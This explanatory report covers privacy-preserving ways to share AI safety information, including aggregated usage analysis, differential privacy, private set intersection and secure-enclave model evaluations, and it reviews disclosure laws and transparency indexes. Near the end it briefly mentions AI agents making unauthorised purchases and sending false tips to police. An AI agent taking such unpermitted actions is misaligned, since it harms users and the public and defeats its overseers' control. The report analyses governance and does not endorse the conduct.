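When people share information ordinarily, the recipient can copy and reuse it. Useful facts also tend to come with irrelevant ones. For example, a driver's licence used to prove someone's age also shows their address. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, add that the sender may have altered the information first. A trusted go-between can help with all of these problems, but then someone has to check the go-between.

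Structured transparency divides the task into five parts:

- Input privacy means that someone can process information without seeing it. A postal service can deliver a sealed letter without reading it.
- Output privacy means that the recipient can't use the answer to work out more about the data behind it. The average salary of two employees fails this test, because each can use it to calculate the other's pay.
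- Input verification means that the recipient can check where the information came from. A bar could check a digital proof, signed by the licensing office, that a customer is over 18 without seeing the customer's date of birth.
- Output verification means that the recipient can check how someone produced the answer. An outside researcher could confirm that a developer ran the researcher's test without changing it.
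- Flow governance settles who can change the rules. A safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys prevents either key holder from acting alone.

Four methods cover some of these parts, and each suits a different kind of question.

| Question | Method | What the recipient gets | What the recipient must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people use a model for? | Aggregation | Descriptions of large groups | The software that sorts the conversations |
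| How many accounts did a developer close? | Differential privacy | An approximate number | The developer's original count |
| Which banned accounts do two developers share? | Private set intersection | The matches | The other developer's list |
| How often does a model fail a secret test? | Secure enclave | A score | The chip's maker, and that the model is the one on sale |

### Grouping conversations

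Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in stages:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
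3. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
4. Claude checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

Anthropic tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after the first stage, and none of the final group summaries contained any. An AI model made these judgments and could have made mistakes, though it had been 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples. A sample of 5,000 could also miss a rare failure in a system meant for millions of conversations. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

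Data about groups of conversations is enough to answer some safety questions well. Anthropic compared how often its safety filters flagged conversations in each group with how worrying Claude judged the group to be. It found that the filters often flagged harmless requests for help with job applications and missed translations of sexually explicit text. Clio also found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation.

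Anthropic caught the spammers with some of Clio's privacy protections switched off. For safety investigations, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. It has to do this to close the accounts, but the published privacy tests therefore don't cover the version used to find attackers.

Minimum group sizes also hide rare dangers. Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts and 12 people ask about the same new way to make a toxin. Their conversations would disappear or end up in a larger group with a vaguer description. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

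### Letting outsiders ask the questions

A later study by other researchers, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), used a similar method. It ran automated classifiers on the conversations of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and of a random comparison group. Nobody had to read the conversations, but the researchers linked the heavy users' survey answers to their usage data.

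In 2026, Anthropic opened Clio, which it renamed "Anthropic Insights", to outside teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that each team wrote its own questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations, and the team received only the groups and totals. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved people handing Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

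The teams could publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but Anthropic could review the results for users' privacy, its confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of the groups in each study, mainly descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards.

Badly worded questions were harder to deal with. The teams could not read the conversations, so they could not easily tell when Claude had misunderstood a question. They practised on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude, if asked to name a problem in every conversation, will find one, however small. A regulator that asked how each chatbot conversation had harmed its user would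 get an alarming and useless answer. Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable".

Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from them. The researchers could not identify anyone, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes in response.

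*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an attacker who could plant conversations in Clio's data, and who already knew a little about a person, could sometimes learn that person's illness from the published summaries. For the tests, the researchers built a local copy of Clio and added invented medical conversations to public chats. The attack succeeded less often with more data, but a few people remained exposed in the largest tests.

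Anthropic replied that such an attack would be extremely difficult in practice, because an outsider wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling. The researchers think the audit should have assumed a stronger attacker, such as an acquaintance of someone running a study. One of them works at Google, a competitor, but the weakness they identify is real, because nobody can prove that the AI models Clio relies on will always follow instructions to leave out private details.

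### Adding noise

Exact figures can also reveal private facts. Suppose a regulator asks how many accounts a developer closed for phishing, and the answer is 130. It then asks for the same figure excluding users at one small marketing firm, and the answer is 129. The regulator now knows that the developer closed one account at that firm for phishing, and may be able to guess whose it was.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and M the method that turns data into a published answer. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers:

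Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε limits how much privacy one record can lose, whereas in the earlier formula for data minimisation it limited the extra harm from sharing less. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure and is zero in the example below.

If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. An answer with a 10% chance of appearing without someone's record must therefore have a chance of between about 6% and 16.5% with it. Anyone who sees the published answer learns very little about whether that person is in the data.

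For a count, the usual method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which makes small errors common and large ones rare. The amount depends on the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the answer. Adding or removing one account changes a count of accounts by 1, so:

- Scale of the noise = sensitivity / ε = 1 / 0.5 = 2
- Standard deviation = √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8

With this scale, moving the true count by 1 changes the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most e^0.5, as the definition requires. About 95% of the time, the published number is within 6 of the true one. For a developer that closed 130 accounts, an error of 6 is less than 5% of the total, which would rarely change a regulator's decision.

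The same noise makes the answer almost useless for rare events. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model helped anyone make a nerve agent last month, and the true count is either 0 or 1. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the regulator's best guess from the published number would be wrong about 39% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This follows from the definition, because an answer that reliably revealed one case would also reveal whether one person was in the data. For such events, the law needs to require incident reports instead of statistics.

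#### Why repeated questions leak

Noise protects people less each time someone asks the same question. If the regulator asked for the phishing figure 100 times and got fresh noise each time, it could average the answers. The standard deviation would fall from 2.8 to 0.28, which is usually low enough to reveal the exact number.

The usual remedy is a privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε for separate answers add up, so 100 answers at 0.5 each total 50. A developer could set a total of 0.5 and allow the regulator ten questions at 0.05 each. The noise in each answer would then have a standard deviation of about 28, which is too much for a useful count of 130 accounts but not for a count of 50,000. A regulator with a limited privacy budget has to decide which questions matter most before it sees any answers.

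The developer must also decide whom a record represents. If the developer counts conversations and one person can have up to 40 of them, protecting that person requires a sensitivity of 40. At ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 113.

#### Private summaries of text

Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to Clio because its summaries are in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues at Google found a way to apply it to such summaries in their system, Urania. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that seem too small. Urania then samples conversations from each remaining group, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword totals, and a language model writes the group's summary from the most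 common keywords without seeing the conversations again.

The guarantee holds even if the language model does not follow instructions about privacy, since the summary can contain only what the protected keywords reveal. The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from grouping, measuring the groups and counting the keywords. If each step used an ε of 0.5, the total would be 1.5.

Keywords carry less detail than summaries of full conversations, and the keyword list may not include a new danger. The noise can also make an empty group look large enough to publish. Urania then gives that group random keywords, so an analyst looking for new risks could waste time on a topic that nobody had discussed. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a language model only to put protected statistics into words. It notes that one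 user with many conversations can affect several groups at once.

### Matching two lists

In the earlier phishing example, either developer could test guesses against the other's coded email addresses. Private set intersection removes this weakness. It lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

One well-known version relies on the fact that raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Developers A and B could use it to compare their lists of banned accounts:

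1. Both turn each email address into a number, h, with the same public formula.
2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, a, and sends B the results.
3. B raises those results to its own secret power, b, and returns them in the same order.
4. B also raises its own numbers to the power b and sends them to A in random order. A raises these to the power a.
5. A compares the two sets. An address on both lists produces the same final number.

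The companies keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backwards. Real systems use far larger numbers, but suppose the prime is 23, the shared address becomes 2, A's secret is 3 and B's is 5. A calculates 2³ = 8, and B turns this into 8⁵, which leaves a remainder of 16. If B goes first, 2⁵ leaves 9, and A turns this into 9³, which also leaves 16.

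A now knows which of its banned accounts B has also banned, and can tell B. A also learns the length of B's list, but not the other addresses on it. To reveal even less, the developers could start with a version that gives only the number of matches. If they found three matches out of 5,000, they might stop there, whereas 900 would suggest that the same attackers were using both services.

The method finds only exact matches, so an attacker can avoid it by using a different address for each service. It also works only if both companies submit honest lists. If A added all its customers to its list of banned accounts, it would find out which of them B had banned. The developers could cap the length of the lists, or have an auditor check a sample of entries and sign the list before the comparison. A match also doesn't prove that either company was right to ban the account, so each would still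 need to review its own evidence before taking further action.

### Testing a model inside a sealed computer

To test a model, an evaluator usually has to send the test questions to the model's developer. The questions may then end up in the training data of a later model, which could score well without being any safer. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind compares this to a student who sees an exam in advance. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but these are among its most valuable secrets.

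A secure enclave is a sealed environment on a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also derives a key from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it, and uses that key to sign a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software in the enclave. Anyone can check the signature and fingerprint before sending data, a step called attestation.

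Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave together:

1. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but not to look inside.
2. Both check the signed fingerprint to confirm which software is running.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the test questions and the code for the test.
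4. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

The code review could expose trade secrets in the code itself. The proposed solution lets each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The evaluator doesn't need to trust the developer to keep the questions secret, but both sides still have to trust the hardware. If the chip's manufacturer colluded with the cloud company, or someone extracted the secret numbers, the protection would fail.

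### The pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, open-source software for this kind of work. Bluemke and colleagues describe an early project with Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. Its aim was to let outside researchers study the companies' recommendation systems through PySyft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) presents the project as one of two cases in which OpenMined's software had been used in real governance work.

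The other case was a 2024 test with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. With everyone on the same call, it took 28 minutes to propose the test, approve it and get the result. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. Most of the overhead was people's time, since the enclave's hardware slows computing by less than 5%.

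That test showed the procedure worked, but neither side risked a real secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced pilots with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. The questions covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses.

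The technical report doesn't give the model's scores, so the pilots are evidence about the method and not about the model's safety. They also fell short of the full design. Some of the code remained closed to inspection because Google could not easily rewrite its model to use only open-source components, and AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not independently rebuild all the enclave's software to check its fingerprint, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to confirm that the cloud was secure, so an evaluator that distrusted Google would have had reason to object.

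Larger models will also be harder to test. The MLCommons pilot used one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the largest models need many chips working together. According to the 2024 report, the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model.

Little public information exists on what this costs. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation* reproduces a record of a two-year, $10,943,400 grant from Open Philanthropy for OpenMined's work on enclaves and model evaluations. The grant paid for years of development, so it is a poor guide to the price of one test. Government interest is growing. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to research private evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

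### Honest answers need honest data

All four methods can run as designed on false information. A developer that wanted a good result could load an unusually cautious model into the enclave and sell a different one. Attestation would show that the agreed software had run, but not that customers use the same model. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public register of audited models, with cryptographic proof that a product's answers come from the model in the register. Until such a register exists, an evaluator could ask the enclave model and the product some of the less sensitive questions and compare their answers.

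Records that a company has left out are harder to detect. If a developer keeps 200 embarrassing incidents out of its database, the total will still exclude them after noise is added. An auditor could compare the total with other evidence, such as customer complaints or the number of accounts the developer closed. For serious disputes, someone may still need to examine a sample of the original records.

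With these methods, the recipient also has to decide what to ask first. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in June how many of its agents had made unauthorised purchases, it would have learned nothing about false police tips. Aggregation is the most useful of the four for finding unexpected problems, because its groups come from the conversations themselves, but it works only when many people do the same thing.

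Once a problem is known, a regulator could use an enclave for its follow-up requests. For example, it could write a program to count the forms that agents had submitted to police websites, and have each developer run it on its own logs. The developers could inspect the program first, and the regulator could check that they had not changed it. The regulator would receive one number from each developer.

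## What does narrow sharing keep from the public?

A regulator could learn how many forms AI agents have sent to the police by collecting one number from each developer. The public would learn the total only if someone published it, and some laws on safety information stop officials from publishing it.

"Transparency" can mean disclosure to any of three audiences, which can do different things with what they learn:

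- Regulators can demand more information, fine a company or order it to change something.
- Qualified researchers can check a company's methods and look for the same problem in other models.
- Everyone else, including customers, journalists and voters, can avoid a product, bring a lawsuit or press for a new law.

A rule can give one audience access to information and deny it to others. When Anthropic let three outside teams study how people use Claude, those researchers could ask questions that regulators and the public could not. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they warn the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not protect them for warning a journalist.

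Disclosure seems to be moving towards the first audience. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. It concluded that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". It also found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

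### Public-records exemptions

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and states have similar laws. An exemption from these laws allows or requires the government to refuse a request. It applies only to the government's copy, so a company can still publish its own. Public-records laws generally don't cover information that private companies send only to each other, which includes most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange.

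The 2015 cybersecurity law, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires federal agencies to withhold from the public, "without discretion", the threat information that companies give them. An official can't release it even if release would do more good than harm. The law also overrides state and local records laws. The 2026 antitrust bill copies the phrase "without discretion" but applies it to the notices that companies must send before they act on an agreement to delay or limit AI development.

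| | 2015 cybersecurity law | 2026 antitrust bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt records | Threat indicators and defensive measures | Notices of agreed delays or limits | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, employees' warnings |
| May regulators use them? | To inform cybersecurity rules, but not to police companies' lawful activities | Only to seek a court order against the companies | Yes |
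| What the law gives the public instead | The government's sharing policies and privacy guidelines | Nothing | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |

The bill's exemption would keep information from other parts of the government as well as from the public. Suppose two developers postpone their models because both could help someone make a biological weapon. Their notice would have to describe that risk, but the U.S. Senate text allows the government to use the notice "solely" for deciding whether to seek an injunction. On a plain reading, the Justice Department couldn't pass the notice to a health agency. The companies could tell the agency themselves, but the bill wouldn't require them to.

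The bill requires no notice when companies only exchange information, so in those cases the government would have no record to withhold. It also exempts from disclosure anything derived from a notice that would reveal the notice's substance. A count of notices probably wouldn't do that, so the department could still publish one.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' warnings from public disclosure, on the grounds that publishing them could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with. This is a good reason to withhold a report while engineers are still repairing a flaw. The reason is weaker after the repair, but the exemption has no end date.

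From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. SB 53 covers few companies and its reporting triggers are narrow, so there may be only one or two reported incidents in a year. The office may then find the report hard to write, because any detail that made it useful could also identify the developer.

### What SB 53 makes companies publish

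SB 53 also requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

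Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. The report must give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Larger developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require any developer to publish its incident reports or say how many people use the model.

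Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These conditions make a redaction easier to question. A reader can learn what kind of information is missing and why from a note such as "two paragraphs on how testers got the model to describe a nerve agent, removed for public safety", but almost nothing from "trade secret" alone. But SB 53 doesn't appoint anyone to compare the redacted and original versions. Only the Attorney General can sue over a document that breaks the rules, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

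An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The final law requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors but does not require an audit.

### The Forum's unpublished agreement

The Frontier Model Forum publishes descriptions of its sharing agreement but not the agreement itself. Felstead also found very few public details about how the sharing works. Outsiders can read that members may use information only for safety and security, but not who decides whether a use qualifies, what happens to a member that breaks the limit, or whether members must remove users' names.

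Keeping the agreement's terms secret affects both people who think companies share too little and people who think they share too much. A user can't check whether the agreement protects private conversations, and a competitor outside the Forum can't check whether members avoid discussing release plans. The 2015 law kept the threat information secret but required the government to publish its rules for handling it. The Forum could likewise publish its terms without exposing any jailbreaks, perhaps leaving out details that would help an attacker.

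### What the transparency index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 AI companies tell the public. It gives one point for each of 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

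The average final score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Companies scored worst on these subjects:

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and its effects | 29% |

The fall since 2024 is partly due to a harder test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

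Still, some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments.

The results on safety were also poor. Four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Three showed how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

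IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, so its secrets are probably worth less to rivals than a frontier developer's. Five of the six Forum members finished in the middle of the index, and the sixth, Microsoft, declined to take part. Wan and colleagues suggest that the companies in the middle want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

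The index counts disclosures and doesn't measure how safe a model is. It scored models current in May 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Since January 2026, another California law has required developers to post documentation about their training data, which may raise the lowest of these scores.

### The argument over closed channels

People report mistakes more honestly if they don't expect to read about themselves in the news. This argument for keeping reports private is strongest for near misses, which outsiders may never hear about otherwise. But it justifies hiding who made the report more than hiding what happened. NASA's aviation reporting system withholds pilots' names and still publishes their accounts. AI developers are harder to disguise, so some of their accounts might have to be published later or with less detail.

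Information hazards justify more secrecy about less material. Nobody outside a small group needs working instructions for getting a model to design a pathogen, and publication can't be undone. But people can also use security as a general excuse for withholding information. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

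Trade secrets are also a reasonable concern, since a developer that had to publish its training methods would be giving rivals research it had paid for. However, secrecy that protects the company may harm the public if the secret concerns a danger.

The main objection to closed channels is that outsiders can't tell whether they work. If the Forum's members shared nothing useful for a year, the public would see much the same brief updates as if the members had prevented a disaster. Regulators can also make mistakes, and outsiders can't point them out without seeing the evidence.

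Closed channels also let companies decide what counts as safety. Partnership on AI found that companies voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. Companies also put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on other safety concerns. An attack on a model harms its developer directly, whereas a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot may increase the developer's revenue. A company can therefore be sincere about safety and still focus more on dangers that affect both itself and its users.

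Confidentiality rules can also lead regulators to protect companies' commercial interests. Under SB 53, officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before they send an incident report even to another state agency. The yearly totals must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. An emergency office has no particular expertise in judging such claims, so it may accept the company's view. The 2015 law goes further and lets a company designate the threat information it submits as proprietary.

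### Two cases from medicine

Drug companies have also kept safety data confidential. In 2001, a journal article on a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine described the drug as generally well tolerated and effective in adolescents. In May 2003 its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, gave the British regulator trial data that pointed to more suicidal behaviour among young people taking the drug. Within about two weeks, the regulator advised doctors not to prescribe it for depression in under-18s. The regulator later said the company could and should have reported the data earlier. In 2015, Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the original trial using the company's detailed records and concluded that the drug was neither safe nor effective for those patients.

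The British regulator acted quickly once it had the data, so this case mainly supports disclosure to regulators. A later case involving the same company is better evidence for disclosure to everyone. New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, and in a 2004 settlement the company agreed to post summaries of its trials online. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic used those summaries to combine 42 trials of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found a higher risk of heart attack. The US Food and Drug Administration had received a similar analysis from the company in 2006 but hadn't yet warned the public.

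Publication let outsiders raise an alarm about rosiglitazone sooner, but the alarm may have been wrong. The agency restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after further review of a large trial did not confirm the higher risk. Neither case proves that secrecy is hiding similar AI harms. Drug trials produce much more uniform data than AI incidents do, so outsiders might find AI records harder to combine.

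### Between secrecy and full publication

Publishing the rules and some yearly totals is probably the easiest improvement. The 2015 law, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires official reviewers to count the indicators that pass through the government's system, look for stray personal data, and consider whether agencies made information public where appropriate. A similar review of the Forum could count the warnings in each category and the members that sent them. Totals can also support research. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that Britain's statistics office receives anonymised card-payment data and publishes it for economic research. AI companies could supply figures on use in each industry in the same way.

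A company that publishes only totals can report 50 warnings without saying whether any of them mattered. Releasing the underlying records later would provide the details. A launch date loses its commercial value on the day of the launch, and a jailbreak becomes less dangerous once every affected developer has fixed it. A law could make such records public after two years unless the company showed a continuing need for secrecy. SB 53's exemption, by contrast, has no time limit. Delay wouldn't work for advice on making weapons, which can stay dangerous for decades, or for users' private conversations.

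Researchers can examine some material that should never become public. Stein and Dunlop want regulators to make AI companies give access to outside assessors and vetted researchers. Access now depends mostly on the companies. Five of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits to use their models, and only Amazon and IBM said how many people had more specialised access. A company that chooses its own researchers can avoid its harshest critics, so a regulator or a university panel should do the vetting. The researchers would also need to be free to publish unwelcome findings, subject only to a review for privacy and security.

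Nobody checks redactions, and an audit of withheld material would help fix that. SB 53 already requires companies to keep the unredacted originals for five years. An independent auditor could read a random sample of the redactions and publish the share that were justified, without revealing any of the text. If the auditor found that 30 of 100 "trade secret" redactions covered only embarrassing test results, readers would know how far to trust the rest. The audit would add one more reader of sensitive documents, but companies wrote them for publication, so they should contain little personal data.

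### What to disclose before training begins

Most of these measures reveal information after a company has built a model, when there is less time to prepare for it. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers what companies could disclose earlier. The paper starts from a promise that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They agreed to be open with the public unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The companies would still give fuller information to trusted recipients such as their home governments.

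Belfield lists eight kinds of information and weighs the case for making each public.

| Information | Benefit of making it public | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Schools and job centres can prepare | Rivals can predict the release |
| Computing power | Others can estimate ability and energy use | It reveals costs |
| Description of the training data | It can show risks, such as the use of biological data | Good datasets are valuable secrets |
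| Expected abilities and risks | Others can later check the prediction | Rivals learn how good the model may be |
| Plans for monitoring during training | The public gets some reassurance | Details could expose weaknesses |
| Location, owner and power source of the computers | Others can estimate emissions | Attackers learn where to aim |
| Security measures | Good practice can spread | Details help attackers |
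| Who will test the model, and with how much time | Others can judge how serious the testing is | Little |

The first four items can also be checked against one another, because a model's abilities depend roughly on its training time, computing power and data. If a company planned to use ten times as much computing power as before but predicted almost no improvement, a government that saw both the plan and the prediction could ask why, while someone who saw only the prediction would have no reason to doubt it.

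The same combination would be very useful to a rival. Belfield argues that disclosure to the public or a government, unlike a private exchange among selected competitors, should not raise antitrust concerns. Public disclosure is safer, but the claim may be too strong. The September 2026 lawsuit over an alleged slowdown relies almost entirely on public statements, though the court has not yet decided whether they show an agreement.

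Belfield suggests that a company could tell the public that its security meets its own commitments, and tell the government which of five standard security levels it has reached. The same approach could work for other items. The public might learn that training will end in the second half of the year and use roughly five times as much computing power as the last model, while the government receives the exact dates and figures.

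For five of the eight items, including training dates and computing power, Belfield says only that someone must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. The Seoul promise was voluntary, so in practice each company decides for itself, and it will give its own losses more weight than the public's. A regulator could set the minimum public detail for each item and let a company publish less only if it gave reasons that an auditor could check.
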